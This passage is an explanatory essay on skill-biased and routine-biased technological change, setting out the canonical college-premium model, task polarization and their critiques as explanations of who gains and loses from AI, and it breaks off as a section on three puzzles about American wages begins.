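# Skill-Biased and Routine-Biased Technological Change as Explanations of Who Gains and Loses from AI

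## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Skill-biased technological change and routine-biased technological change are economists' two standard explanations of how new technology changes the distribution of pay. In the skill-bias explanation, technology raises demand for skilled workers, usually university graduates, relative to everyone else. In the routine-bias explanation, machines take over work that follows explicit rules, whatever that work pays. Economists developed both to explain the effects of computers and industrial machinery. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the debate because it does much of the work that people go to university to learn.

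For decades, new technology seemed to benefit graduates. David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports American earnings by education in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022). Between 1979 and 2017, the weekly earnings of men in full-time work, after inflation, rose by 43 percent for those with a postgraduate degree and by 12 percent for those with only a four-year degree. They fell by 21 percent for men with only a high school diploma. Women's earnings rose at every level of education, though very little at the lowest. Meanwhile, the share of working hours supplied by people with at least a bachelor's degree grew from under 15 percent in 1963 to over 35 percent in 2017. A larger supply of graduates would usually lower their wages. Their wages rose instead, so demand for graduates was growing even faster than supply, and computers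 were the obvious likely cause.

Universities had little reason to worry about the automation of assembly-line and secretarial work because, as Steele (2024) points out, it raised the value of what they sold by default. Generative AI, meaning systems such as large language models that produce text, code or images on request, can draft reports and write software, which is work that graduates often do. Graduates should gain again if technology favours skilled workers as such, but they may lose if it lowers the pay of whoever does the work that machines have just become able to do. Can skill bias account for AI's effects on the distribution of pay, and if not, what explains them better? Much of the confusion in this debate comes from loose use of a few words, especially "skill".

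### Skill, task and occupation

Tasks, skills and occupations differ, though people use "skilled work", "skilled workers" and "skilled jobs" interchangeably. A task is a unit of work that produces output, and a skill is a capacity the worker brings to it. Autor (2024) puts the distinction between tasks and skills first among the ingredients of a model of technology and work. An occupation is a bundle of tasks under one name.

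The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, an entry in the US government's guide to occupations, lists many tasks that paralegals do, including gathering the facts of a case, researching statutes and articles, drafting contracts and letters, obtaining affidavits, filing briefs with the court, and telephoning witnesses to arrange interviews. The occupation is the whole bundle of tasks, and its boundaries depend partly on how statisticians classify jobs. American statisticians sort workers into occupations by their job duties, so O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, a page in a government-sponsored database of occupations, groups together job titles such as "Immigration Paralegal", "Legal Clerk" and "Law Associate".

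A paralegal's skill is harder to measure because the usual measures can give different results. Most people enter the occupation with a two-year associate's degree or a certificate, but some employers want a bachelor's degree and others accept a high school diploma plus experience. A paralegal with only the diploma and fifteen years in an immigration practice is less skilled than a new graduate if skill is measured by education, but more skilled if it is measured by experience. Wages don't resolve this, because they depend on the employer as well as the worker. The median paralegal in the federal government earned $77,940 in May 2024, compared with $59,800 in legal services. Across the occupation, the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $39,710 and the highest-paid tenth more than $98,990.

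Most research in this field measures skill by education, which is reasonable because surveys record it and it doesn't change when technology does. Measuring skill by wages is convenient but nearly circular when the aim is to explain wages. Still, education is a crude proxy, and a finding that AI helps "less skilled" workers can mean non-graduates, newcomers or poor performers, who may be quite different people.

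Technology mostly changes particular tasks rather than whole occupations. A program that searches case law changes how paralegals do legal research, but not their phone calls to witnesses. Several occupations can share a task (lawyers do legal research too), and a firm can move it from an associate to a paralegal, or from a paralegal to a machine, as costs change. So the claim that AI threatens paralegals combines at least two claims: that AI can do some of their tasks, and that employers will want fewer paralegals once it does. Measures of exposure estimate how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what a technology can do, so they help assess only the first claim.

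### Measuring gaps in pay

The skill premium, or college premium, is the ratio of the average wage of skilled workers to that of less skilled workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) provides a rough current figure. In the third quarter of 2026, the median full-time worker aged 25 or over with at least a bachelor's degree earned $1,752 a week, and the median worker with only a high school diploma earned $993, a ratio of 1.76. This figure is rough because it compares unadjusted medians. Researchers normally compare averages and hold the mix of age or experience and of men and women constant, so that they don't mistake a change in who has a degree for a change in what a degree is worth.

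The 90:10 ratio is the wage of the worker at the 90th percentile divided by that of the worker at the 10th, regardless of their education. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings* (2026), those wages are $2,919 and $634 a week for all full-time workers, a ratio of about 4.6.

Both measures are needed because much inequality lies within education groups. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, the 90:10 ratio is about 4.5, nearly as high as for the whole workforce. A tenth of those graduates earn less than $854 a week, which is below the high school median, while the best-paid tenth of workers with only a high school diploma earn more than the median graduate. A technology could therefore narrow the college premium and raise the 90:10 ratio at the same time, for example by cutting pay for mid-earning graduates and raising it for the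 best-paid ones. Autor cites an estimate that widening gaps between education groups made up about 60 percent of the growth in US earnings inequality between 1980 and 2017, but only 40 percent of the growth after 2000.

Both figures include only people with full-time jobs. A worker who loses a poorly paid job and finds nothing else drops out of the data, which can lower measured inequality.

Economists usually report changes in these ratios in log points. One log point is a hundredth of a unit of natural logarithm. For small changes it is close to one percent, so a 3 percent raise is 2.96 log points. The two measures differ more for large gaps, and the 76 percent premium above is 57 log points. Log points are useful because they treat increases and decreases symmetrically. A wage that goes from $1,000 to $1,250 rises by 25 percent, but if it returns to $1,000 it falls by only 20 percent,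 so the percentages suggest a net gain where there is none. In log points, the change is 22 in each direction.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily employers replace one input with another when the inputs' relative price changes. Suppose employers hire 100 graduates for every 100 non-graduates, and the graduates' relative wage then rises by 10 log points. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio of graduates to non-graduates falls by 20 log points, to about 82 per hundred. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by only 5 log points, to about 95 per hundred. An elasticity of zero means that employers use the inputs in fixed proportions, as when each bus needs one driver no matter how much drivers are paid.

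Economists studying the college premium mostly use the elasticity in reverse, to work out how much relative wages must change when relative supply changes. If the number of graduates relative to non-graduates grows by 10 log points and nothing else changes, their relative wage has to fall by 5 log points at an elasticity of 2, or by 20 at an elasticity of 0.5, before employers will hire them all. The estimate of how much technology must have raised demand for graduates to keep the premium up therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody observes directly.

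### Automation and augmentation

Automation transfers a task from workers to machines or software, while augmentation makes workers more productive at a task they still perform. Autor's example of automation is the photocopier, which replaced the labour of people who had duplicated documents with carbon paper. His example of augmentation is the spreadsheet, which let financial analysts do their analysis faster and in more depth. But he adds in a footnote that the spreadsheet may well have been automation for a bookkeeper whose job was routine calculation. Whether a technology automates or augments therefore depends on the particular worker's task, so it is a mistake to classify whole technologies as one or the other.

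Whether a technology automates or augments work does not determine whether workers gain or lose. Machines that take over part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. Autor's examples are a statistician's computer and a construction crew's power tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to make paralegals more efficient at research and at preparing documents, which sounds like augmentation, but warns that this may reduce demand for them. It projects 376,800 paralegal jobs in 2034, almost the same as the 376,200 in 2024. If each paralegal gets through more work and clients don't want more of it, a firm needs fewer paralegals. The effect on pay depends on how much extra work the lower cost brings in and on who else can do the remaining tasks.

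### Robots, software and AI

"Technology" covers machines with very different limits. A robot is a programmable machine that does physical work, such as welding a car body. Robots work best where engineers have arranged the surroundings to suit them. Autor contrasted the predictable factory floor with the variable places where people live and receive services, and expected robots to spread into those places much more slowly than AI would advance.

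Rule-following software means ordinary computer programs, such as a payroll system. A programmer sets out the steps, branches and exceptions beforehand, and the machine executes them. Tasks that people can fully write down in this way are called routine, whether they are manual or cognitive. A task can be repetitive without being routine in this sense. Cleaning hotel rooms is repetitive, but the cleaner has to decide what is rubbish and what belongs to the guest. In Autor's example, a soda can on the floor is probably rubbish, while a perfume bottle in the same spot probably fell there. Nobody has a complete list of rules for making these decisions. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the general problem as "We know more than we can tell", and for decades it roughly limited what programmers could automate.

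AI that learns from data gets past this limit. Autor uses the example of a chair. A programmer who tries to define one by rules will either exclude stools and rocking chairs or include tables and countertops. Developers instead train a learning system on many labelled pictures until it picks up which features go with the label "chair", and it can then classify new pictures. Nobody writes the rule down, and in general nobody can find it by inspecting the finished system. Large language models also learn from examples, mostly text.

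These categories overlap. A robot is a kind of body and AI is a way of producing behaviour, so one machine can combine the two. Tyson and Zysman (2022), in *Automation, AI & Work*, describe AI as adding intelligence to the tools that already replace people in physical tasks, and call it "routine-biased technological change on steroids". The phrase is a little odd, because they also expect AI to replace people in more and more non-routine cognitive work. Once that happens, some property of tasks other than being routine must explain which ones are vulnerable.

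### Four accounts in four decades

Autor's 2022 review, which also appeared as a chapter of Brookings' *An Inclusive Future?* (2022), describes four stages by which economists arrived at this difficulty. The first is the education race. In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen tried to explain why the wages of highly educated workers in the Netherlands kept rising even as their numbers grew. He described a race between technology and schooling. When technology pulls ahead, the educated earn relatively more, and when schooling catches up, the gap closes. This fits the American college premium well, but in its simple form technology makes no group of workers worse off, and the pay of less educated American men fell for decades even as their share of the workforce shrank. The task-polarization account explained that decline by proposing that computers replace people in routine tasks. Many of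 those tasks were in mid-paid clerical and production jobs, so employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale while the middle shrank. But this account treated the list of tasks as fixed, and new kinds of work keep appearing. By one estimate Autor cites, more than 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. A third group of models therefore set automation against the creation of new tasks. Autor calls the fourth stage uncertainty, because with AI economists can no longer assume that computers do only what someone has spelled out.

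In a May 2022 review, six months before ChatGPT was released, Autor proposed keeping the older framework of tasks but dropping its confidence about which tasks machines will take. Autor cautiously predicted that the most skilled would probably continue to gain from computers, but that machines might take over the main tasks of people whose highest degree is a bachelor's.

A credential has lost its value in this way before. Around 1900, American high school graduates were an elite who earned substantial premiums as bookkeepers and clerks, processing information for big businesses. Autor writes that there is now little difference in pay between people with a high school diploma and people without one. This is somewhat too strong, since the latest raw figures show that the median worker with a diploma earns $993 a week, 21 percent more than the $819 earned by the median worker without one. But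 that is a modest premium for what was once an elite qualification. The bachelor's degree is no longer rare either, as 48 percent of American full-time workers aged 25 and over now have one.

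## Skill-biased technological change

The value of a qualification depends on how many people hold it and how much employers want its holders' skills. Tinbergen described these two forces as a race between schooling and technology. The theory of skill-biased technological change expresses that race as an equation, in what economists now call the canonical model. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, fitted the equation to American wages. Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, extended the analysis back to 1890 and published a book with the same title a year later.

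### The equation

The model has a single product and two kinds of worker, skilled and unskilled, which in practice usually means people with and without college degrees. Firms combine the two kinds of work to make output Y:

Y = [(AH × H)^((σ−1)/σ) + (AL × L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

H and L are the amounts of skilled and unskilled labour. AH and AL measure how much effective work each kind of worker supplies per hour, so a technology that doubles AH lets one graduate do the work of two. σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of labour. The model assumes that firms pay each worker what one more worker of that kind would add to output. Dividing the skilled wage wH by the unskilled wage wL and taking changes in logarithms then gives the equation that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, use to summarize the model:

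d ln(wH/wL) = −(1/σ) d ln(H/L) + ((σ−1)/σ) d ln(AH/AL)

The left side is the change in the logarithm of the skill premium. The first term on the right is the effect of schooling, where H/L is the supply of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. The minus sign means that a larger relative supply lowers the premium, but by less when σ is large. The second term is the effect of technology, where AH/AL is the productivity of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. Technological change is skill-biased when this term is positive.

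A rise in AH/AL raises the skill premium only if σ is greater than 1, because (σ−1)/σ is otherwise not positive. When σ is below 1, the premium falls. For example, suppose a hospital needs one nurse at every operation, and its surgeons learn to operate twice as fast. Unless it can also get twice as much work from its nurses, it now has more surgeons than it can use, and surgeons' relative pay falls. When σ is above 1, firms shift towards the things that the more productive skilled workers make, and the premium rises. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) reports that estimates of σ for graduates and non-graduates typically lie between 1 and 2.5.

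### A worked example

With σ = 1.4, the two fractions are 1/1.4 = 0.71 and 0.4/1.4 = 0.29. If the relative supply of graduates stays fixed and the premium rises by 10 log points, the relative productivity of graduates must have risen by 10/0.29, or about 35 log points. In percentages, graduates have become 42 percent more productive relative to everyone else, but their relative pay has risen only 10.5 percent. Pay rises less than productivity because making graduates more productive lowers the price of their work, just as adding more graduates would. Each graduate supplies 35 log points more effective work, but the extra work lowers its relative price by 35/1.4 = 25 log points, so relative pay rises by only 10.

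In practice, the relative supply of American graduates grew by about 4.5 log points a year between 1963 and 1987, or 45 in a decade. That alone would lower the premium by 32 log points. For the premium to rise by 10 log points anyway, technology has to contribute 42, so the relative productivity of skilled workers has to rise by nearly 150 log points, more than quadrupling in ten years. At σ = 2, it has to rise by only 65 log points, a little less than doubling.

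### What the model explained

Using surveys of about 1.4 million workers, Katz and Murphy found that the college premium rose in the 1960s, fell in the 1970s and rose steeply in the 1980s. The swings were widest among young workers. Among those with up to five years' experience, college graduates earned 1.61 times as much as high school graduates in 1969, 1.44 times as much in 1979 and 1.82 times as much in 1987. If technology alone were responsible, it would have had to raise the premium in the 1960s, lower it in the 1970s and raise it again in the 1980s.

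Katz and Murphy instead assumed that demand for graduates grew at a constant rate and tested whether changes in supply could produce the swings. They divided the workforce into "college equivalents" and "high school equivalents". A person with some college, for example, counted as 0.69 of a high school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate. They then regressed the log premium on the log of relative supply and a time trend, which represents technology. A 10 log point rise in relative supply went with a 7.1 log point fall in the premium, and the trend raised the premium by 3.3 log points a year. Because the coefficient on supply is −1/σ, the estimate of σ is 1/0.709, or 1.41.

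The supply of graduates grew slowly until 1971, quickly for most of the 1970s and slowly again in the 1980s. Combined with steady technological change, this uneven growth could account for most of the swings in the premium, though the regression missed the turn between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. Katz and Murphy were also cautious about their estimate of σ, because it came from only 25 yearly figures, each closely related to the one before.

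Autor, Goldin and Katz made the same comparison of supply and demand for 1914 to 2017, using an estimated σ of 1.62. The table gives their results in log points per year, rounded to one decimal place. Relative demand is the rate at which employers would have raised the ratio of graduates to non-graduates if relative wages had not changed. It equals 1.62 times the change in the premium, plus the growth in supply.

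| Period | College premium | Relative supply of graduates | Implied relative demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1939–1959 | −0.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1959–1979 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 1979–1999 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 1999–2017 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The term "skill-biased technological change" understates the role of schooling in this history. Demand for graduates grew throughout the twentieth century, and their wage premium rose sharply when the supply of graduates stopped keeping up. Autor, Goldin and Katz compared the years after 1979 with the four decades before and found that slower growth in supply explained 62 percent of the premium's faster growth, while faster growth in demand explained 38 percent. Americans born in 1951 had nearly six more years of schooling by age 30 than those born in 1876, but those born in 1987 had only about one year more than those born in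 1951.

### Where the model stopped fitting

The last row of the table shows implied demand growth falling by almost half after 1999, just as the internet was spreading through offices, which is awkward for a theory about technology. Autor, Goldin and Katz date the slowdown to the early 1990s and call it puzzling. They could fit the whole century only by letting the trend's slope change. In the version they used for their main results, technology raises the premium by 1.0 log point a year before 1959, by 2.6 from 1959 to 1992 and by 1.7 after that. Those dates come from the wage data that the model is supposed to explain, and nothing in the model predicts them.

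Even with such adjustments, the fit has worsened. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, reports that the college premium has been flat since 2015 and that the model he developed with Goldin predicts a higher premium in the 2020s than workers receive. The gap opened mainly after the pandemic. Katz's slides for the same talk list remote work, AI, a tight labour market and inflation as possible causes, each with a question mark.

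Economists disagree about why the premium stopped rising. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, let the model's parameters vary over time and attribute the stagnation mostly to slower skill-biased technological change. *What happened to the college wage premium*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, also rules out supply as the cause, because growing numbers of graduates lowered their pay about as much in the 1980s, when the premium rose, as in the 2010s, when it didn't. It argues that employers now substitute more readily between graduates and other workers, so σ has changed. O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi (2026), in *Working in an Immaterial World*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using industry data for the United States, Britain and six EU countries from 1995 to 2019. They measured technology directly, through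 investment in computing and in intangible assets such as research and design, and found that it still favoured graduates, but that the number of graduates grew fast enough to lower the premium in most countries.

Katz calculates that rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 percent between 2000 and 2023. The calculation applies one year's returns to schooling to workers in another year and measures how much inequality changes. Much of the remaining growth is in inequality among graduates, while inequality among non-graduates has hardly changed. A model with one wage for all skilled workers cannot explain growing inequality among graduates.

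### The timing of computers

Other economists had criticized the theory long before the premium flattened. In *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, Card and DiNardo (2002) compared the spread of computers with changes in wage inequality. IBM released its personal computer in 1981. A quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and half did in 1997, and the internet grew fastest in the second half of the 1990s. If computers were driving inequality, it should have risen throughout the 1980s and 1990s. Yet among men in full-time, year-round work, 85 percent of the 1980s increase in wage dispersion came before 1985, when few workers had a personal computer. None of the paper's three measures of wage inequality changed noticeably between 1988 and 2000.

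Part of the answer is that, in the race model, the premium depends on the supply of skilled workers as well as on technology, so it can jump when supply grows more slowly, even if technology advances steadily. Firms may also take years to reorganize around a new machine, as Card and DiNardo acknowledge. In *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2008), Autor, Katz and Kearney replied to them and other critics that total inequality is a misleading measure for the 1990s. The gap between the 90th percentile and the middle kept growing, but total inequality did not show this because the lower half of the distribution followed a different path. Their reply supports the claim that demand for the best-paid workers continued to rise, but it is less helpful to the simple theory, in which more skill should bring a larger gain all the way up the scale.

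Card and DiNardo's comparison of men and women is harder to answer. In some versions of the theory, new technology favours workers who use computers, while in others it favours workers who already earn more. American women used computers at work more than men did but earned less, so the first version predicts a narrower gender pay gap and the second a wider one. The gap narrowed. But the difference in computer use between graduates and non-graduates was much larger among men, so the first version also predicts a larger rise in the college premium for men. The premium rose by about 15 log points for both sexes in the 1980s, which fits the second version but not the first.

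### Falling wages and slow productivity growth

The equation describes relative wages, so the skill premium can rise while everyone's pay grows. The model predicts this when skilled workers become more productive, because total output rises and unskilled work becomes scarce relative to skilled work, which raises the unskilled wage too. In this model, real unskilled wages can fall only if unskilled workers become less productive or more numerous. In Katz and Murphy's data, real weekly wages fell by 4 log points between 1979 and 1987 for workers with exactly twelve years of schooling, and by nearly 20 for the youngest men among them. Card and DiNardo describe a version of the model that can produce such a loss. Technology also changes the weight of each kind of labour in production, making skilled workers more valuable at the margin and unskilled workers less so. Their example, from the economist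 George Johnson, is the introduction of robots in manufacturing. But this explanation draws on a different theory, in which machines take over particular tasks. Weaker unions and a falling real minimum wage may also explain part of the loss.

Acemoglu and Restrepo objected that explaining the premium by skill-biased technological change requires faster productivity growth than occurred. The trend in Katz and Murphy's regression adds 3.3 log points a year to the premium. Dividing by (σ−1)/σ, which is 0.29 at their estimate, gives the growth in skilled productivity needed to produce that trend, 11.3 percent a year for 24 years. Multiplying that growth by skilled workers' share of income gives its contribution to growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the contribution at 1.9 percent a year or more, even if unskilled workers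 did not improve at all. Actual total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year.

The size of this discrepancy depends on σ. With Katz and Murphy's trend in supply and Autor, Goldin and Katz's estimate of 1.62 for σ, skilled productivity has to grow by about 7 percent a year, which would contribute roughly 1.2 percent to total productivity, the same as the observed figure. The figures then agree, but they imply, implausibly, that all productivity growth for a quarter of a century came from graduates becoming more productive, and none from better machines or more capable factory workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that technology must also be able to change the premium without large gains in productivity, as it can when a machine takes over a task and does it only slightly more cheaply.

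### Why the model cannot forecast the effects of AI

Economists can't observe AH/AL, so they choose a value for σ and infer from wages and supply how much AH/AL must have changed. Katz and Murphy plotted the demand implied by several values of σ. With σ at 0.5, demand for graduates grew fairly steadily from 1963 to 1987. With σ at 4, it slowed in the 1970s and accelerated greatly in the 1980s, which would suggest that a technological revolution had begun. Both series fit the same wage data perfectly. Under the heading "Technology or Tautology?", Card and DiNardo pointed out that an economist can report skill-biased change whenever relative wages and relative supply fail to move in opposite directions.

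For older technology, Katz cites independent evidence from firms and industries that hired a larger share of graduates even as graduates became more expensive, and from studies of particular events such as the arrival of broadband in Norway. This evidence makes it reasonable to believe that computers favoured graduates, but it doesn't carry over to AI because the model doesn't describe what a technology does. AH/AL rises if AI makes lawyers more productive relative to their clerks, and falls if AI brings the clerks' productivity closer to the lawyers'. The equation is consistent with either outcome, so economists need wage data from after the change to tell which one occurred.

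José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín find that the log college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to an abstract posted on Marginal Revolution (*The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, 2026). In the canonical model, this implies the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in a series that starts in 1914. With σ at 1.62, a drop of 5.1 log points implies falling demand unless the relative supply of graduates grew by more than about 8 log points over the four years. But the calculation gives the same result whether the cause is AI, the end of a hiring boom or anything else that affects graduates' pay. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract, doubts that AI is responsible. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence on which jobs fared worse.

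*Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (Bloom, Prettner and colleagues, 2025) adds AI to the model as a separate input, treating robots as substitutes mainly for low-skill workers and AI as a substitute mainly for high-skill workers. It shows that AI lowers the skill premium as long as AI is a closer substitute for high-skill workers than low-skill workers are. This gives researchers a clear condition to measure. But the direction of the effect depends on an assumption about what AI can replace, which can't be tested using the supply and wages of graduates before AI arrived.

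### Skill as the ability to learn new technology

One variant does explain why graduates would gain. In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) propose that skilled workers have an advantage with any new technology because they learn to use it faster. As the technology ages, manufacturers standardize it, knowledge of it spreads and other workers catch up. Computers would therefore favour graduates for a few decades, until everyone could use one.

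In this model, the premium that graduates earn depends on the mix of old and new technologies in use. If inventions arrive at a constant rate, the mix and the premium stay the same, however fast that rate is. If the rate doubles, new technologies are at first unusually common and the premium rises. As the extra inventions age, the mix and the premium return to their earlier levels, even if the faster rate continues.

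To test this, Hassan and his co-authors searched American patents for technical terms that were absent from ordinary English before 1930, matched them to Wikipedia entries on technologies, and then looked for the same terms in 300 million job advertisements. According to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), 57 percent of the jobs that involve a technology require a degree when it first emerges, compared with 34 percent eighty years later. Between 25 and 30 influential new technologies appeared each year before 1970, almost 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. With these rates as input, the model produces a 32 percent rise in the college premium between 1980 and 2010, followed by a levelling off. It also explains why the premium rose first among young workers, who learn faster, and in dense cities, where new technologies arrive earlier.

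Because the advertisements all date from 2010 to 2023, differences between old and new technologies could reflect less demanding inventions in the 1940s rather than ageing. But in *New Technologies and the College Premium* (2025), an earlier draft, Hassan and his co-authors also followed individual technologies for up to 13 years, and the share of graduates fell within them too. They infer each advertisement's requirements from its occupation, counting any job for a paralegal as 45 percent graduate, so they would miss a change in what employers ask of paralegals.

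Newness also explains less of the premium than the 32 percent suggests. The growing supply of graduates pushed their pay down throughout, so demand had to rise much more than the premium did. In the 2025 draft, demand has risen 105 log points since 1980, and the pace of new technology accounts for about a quarter of that. The other three quarters is the unexplained bias that Katz and Murphy had inferred from wages.

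On this account, whether AI favors graduates depends on how long people take to learn to use it, rather than on a bias inherent in the technology. A burst of new AI tools should help graduates for as long as the tools are hard to use, which may not be long for an assistant that takes instructions in plain English. However, the model covers only technologies that people operate, so it cannot describe AI that does a graduate's work on its own.

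## Routine-biased technological change

Evidence that demand for graduates has risen does not explain how computers make graduates more useful. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain this by studying tasks instead of diplomas. They proposed that computers replace workers in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and make workers more productive at problem-solving and complex communication. Economists now call this routine-biased technological change.

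A task is routine if people can write down the rules for doing it, regardless of how hard they find it. Adding up a long ledger is routine, although many people find it difficult. Most adults could drive through city traffic in 2003, but the task was non-routine because nobody could write down how drivers make sense of what they see.

### Four kinds of task

The theory sorts tasks by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly mental or physical. The table gives examples from the 2003 paper, along with the paper's predictions of how computers would affect the people doing each kind of work.

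| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, serving customers at a bank counter. Computers replace many workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuasion, managing people. Computers make workers much more productive. |
| Manual | Sorting items, repetitive assembly. Computers replace many workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

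Later papers often call non-routine cognitive tasks "abstract" and non-routine manual tasks simply "manual".

Autor and colleagues expressed the main idea as an equation for output Q:

Q = (LR + C)^(1−β) × LN^β

LR is routine labour, LN is non-routine labour, and C is computer capital, counted in units that each do as much as one unit of routine labour. β is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. A firm can replace routine workers with computers one for one, so it won't pay them more than the computers would cost, and their wage falls as computing gets cheaper. Non-routine workers gain because they use the results of routine work, as a lawyer uses a search of past cases, and cheaper computing makes more of that work available. With β at 0.5, a 10 log point fall in the price of computing lowers the wage for routine work by 10 log points and raises the wage for non-routine work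 by 10. Some routine workers then switch to non-routine tasks, so computers supply all of the extra routine work.

Non-routine manual tasks do not appear in this equation because Autor and colleagues expected computers to have little effect on them. The winners are therefore mostly graduates, and the theory began more as an explanation of skill bias than as a rival to it. They estimated that changes in tasks could account for 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998.

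"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" measured tasks with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government guide whose examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. The study ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they involved in 1960, then tracked the average worker's position in each ranking. Between 1970 and 1998, the average rose by 11.5 percentiles for managing and dealing with people and by 6.8 for analytic work, while it fell by 8.7 for routine cognitive work and by 4.3 for routine manual work. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, before computers were common. The shift away from routine tasks occurred at every level of education, so it wasn't simply a result of more people going to college. Industries that did more routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers, as the theory predicts, although routine work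 explained only a tenth of the variation in adoption between industries.

The measures fit the definition of routine work only loosely, because they don't directly show whether a programmer could write the task down. The rating for routine manual work was finger dexterity, which surgeons also need. The rating for routine cognitive work was adaptability to jobs with set limits, tolerances or standards.

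### From routine tasks to polarization

Goos and Manning (2004), in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, realized that the theory, unlike skill bias, predicts that low-paid non-routine manual jobs will grow as a share of employment. Routine jobs such as bookkeeping and skilled factory work require precision, so they were never the worst paid. Non-routine jobs are mostly at the two ends of the pay scale, with professionals and managers at the top and cleaners and shelf-fillers at the bottom. The work at the bottom pays little because it depends on hand-eye coordination, which nearly everyone has, but machines lacked that coordination and could not replace these workers. When computers replace routine workers, the middle shrinks. The top grows because easier access to information makes professionals more productive. The bottom's share grows because machines hardly raise productivity there, so any extra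 demand for cleaning or cooked meals requires more people.

The result is polarization, in which employment or wages grow at the top and bottom of the distribution relative to the middle. If technology simply favoured skill, employment growth should instead rise steadily with a job's pay.

Goos and Manning first used American data from 1983 to check where routine work fell in the wage distribution. In the middle third, 63 percent of workers had jobs that needed above-average amounts of routine cognitive work, and 58 percent had jobs that needed above-average amounts of routine manual work. Both shares were higher than in the top or bottom third. Non-routine cognitive work was concentrated in the top third, where 88 percent of workers had jobs that needed an above-average amount of it, compared with 17 percent in the bottom third.

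Goos and Manning ranked about 370 British occupations by their median wage and measured how employment in each changed between the 1970s and 1999. The best-paid fifth of jobs grew most, mainly through professional and managerial work in finance and business services. The worst-paid tenth also grew, mainly in services, while clerical and skilled manufacturing jobs in the middle declined. The pattern held for men and women separately, and when they counted hours instead of workers, so the growth of female employment and part-time work alone did not explain it.

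Acemoglu and Autor reported similar changes for the United States in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011), a handbook chapter that made the task approach standard among labour economists. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) extended the figures to 2012. Four middle-skill groups (sales, office work, skilled production and machine operation) made up 60 percent of American employment in 1979, 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. Professional, technical and managerial jobs grew throughout. Low-paid service jobs, such as food preparation and personal care, held a flat share of employment from 1959 to 1979 but then grew quickly. Middle-wage occupations also lost employment share in each of 16 European Union countries between 1993 and 2010. These countries have different unions, schools and minimum wages, so the similar changes suggest a common cause, which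 could include trade as well as technology.

American employment has since stopped polarizing. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) reports that employment has declined in both low-paid and middle-paid occupations and grown in highly paid ones, and that growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled. This pattern looks more like what skill bias predicts. Retail sales employment fell by 25 percent in a decade, probably because of online shopping. A machine can replace workers without imitating them, since a website can take a shop assistant's customers without doing the assistant's physical tasks.

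### Pay at the bottom

If employers want more cleaners and fewer clerks, cleaners' pay should rise relative to clerks' pay. Goos and Manning found that it fell in their British data, and admitted that this was a problem for the theory.

Autor argues that jobs can polarize without wages polarizing, because pay also depends on who else can do the work. A surge in demand for lawyers raises their pay for years because new lawyers take years to train. But almost anyone can become a cleaner within weeks, including people who have just lost a routine job, so new workers can hold cleaners' wages down even while employment grows.

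*Routine-biased technological change and wages by education level* (Bosquet, Maarek and Moiteaux, 2021) found evidence of this crowding in American local labour markets. It compared places whose industries made them more or less vulnerable to the national decline in routine jobs. Where the initial share of routine jobs was 5.7 percentage points higher, wages over the next decade fell by an extra 3.3 percent for people who had not been to college and 2.5 percent for people with less than four years of college. People with four-year degrees lost little or nothing. More than 80 percent of the losses came from lower pay within occupations and industries rather than from people moving into worse-paid jobs. Cleaners and care workers also lost pay, although machines had not taken over their tasks.

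Polarization can increase inequality even if no occupation's pay changes, because it moves workers from middle-paying jobs into high- and low-paying ones. The published version of the British study, Goos and Manning's *Lousy and lovely jobs* (2007), attributes to job polarization half of the growth in the pay gap between the 90th percentile and the median, and a third of the growth in the gap between the median and the 10th percentile. That leaves much of the increase to be explained by changes in what particular jobs pay.

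### Three puzzles about American wages

From the late 1980s, American wages polarized for a while, with the median wage falling relative to wages at both the top and the bottom. Routine bias seemed to explain this, but *Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality* (Danieli, 2026) describes three facts that the usual version of the theory cannot explain.

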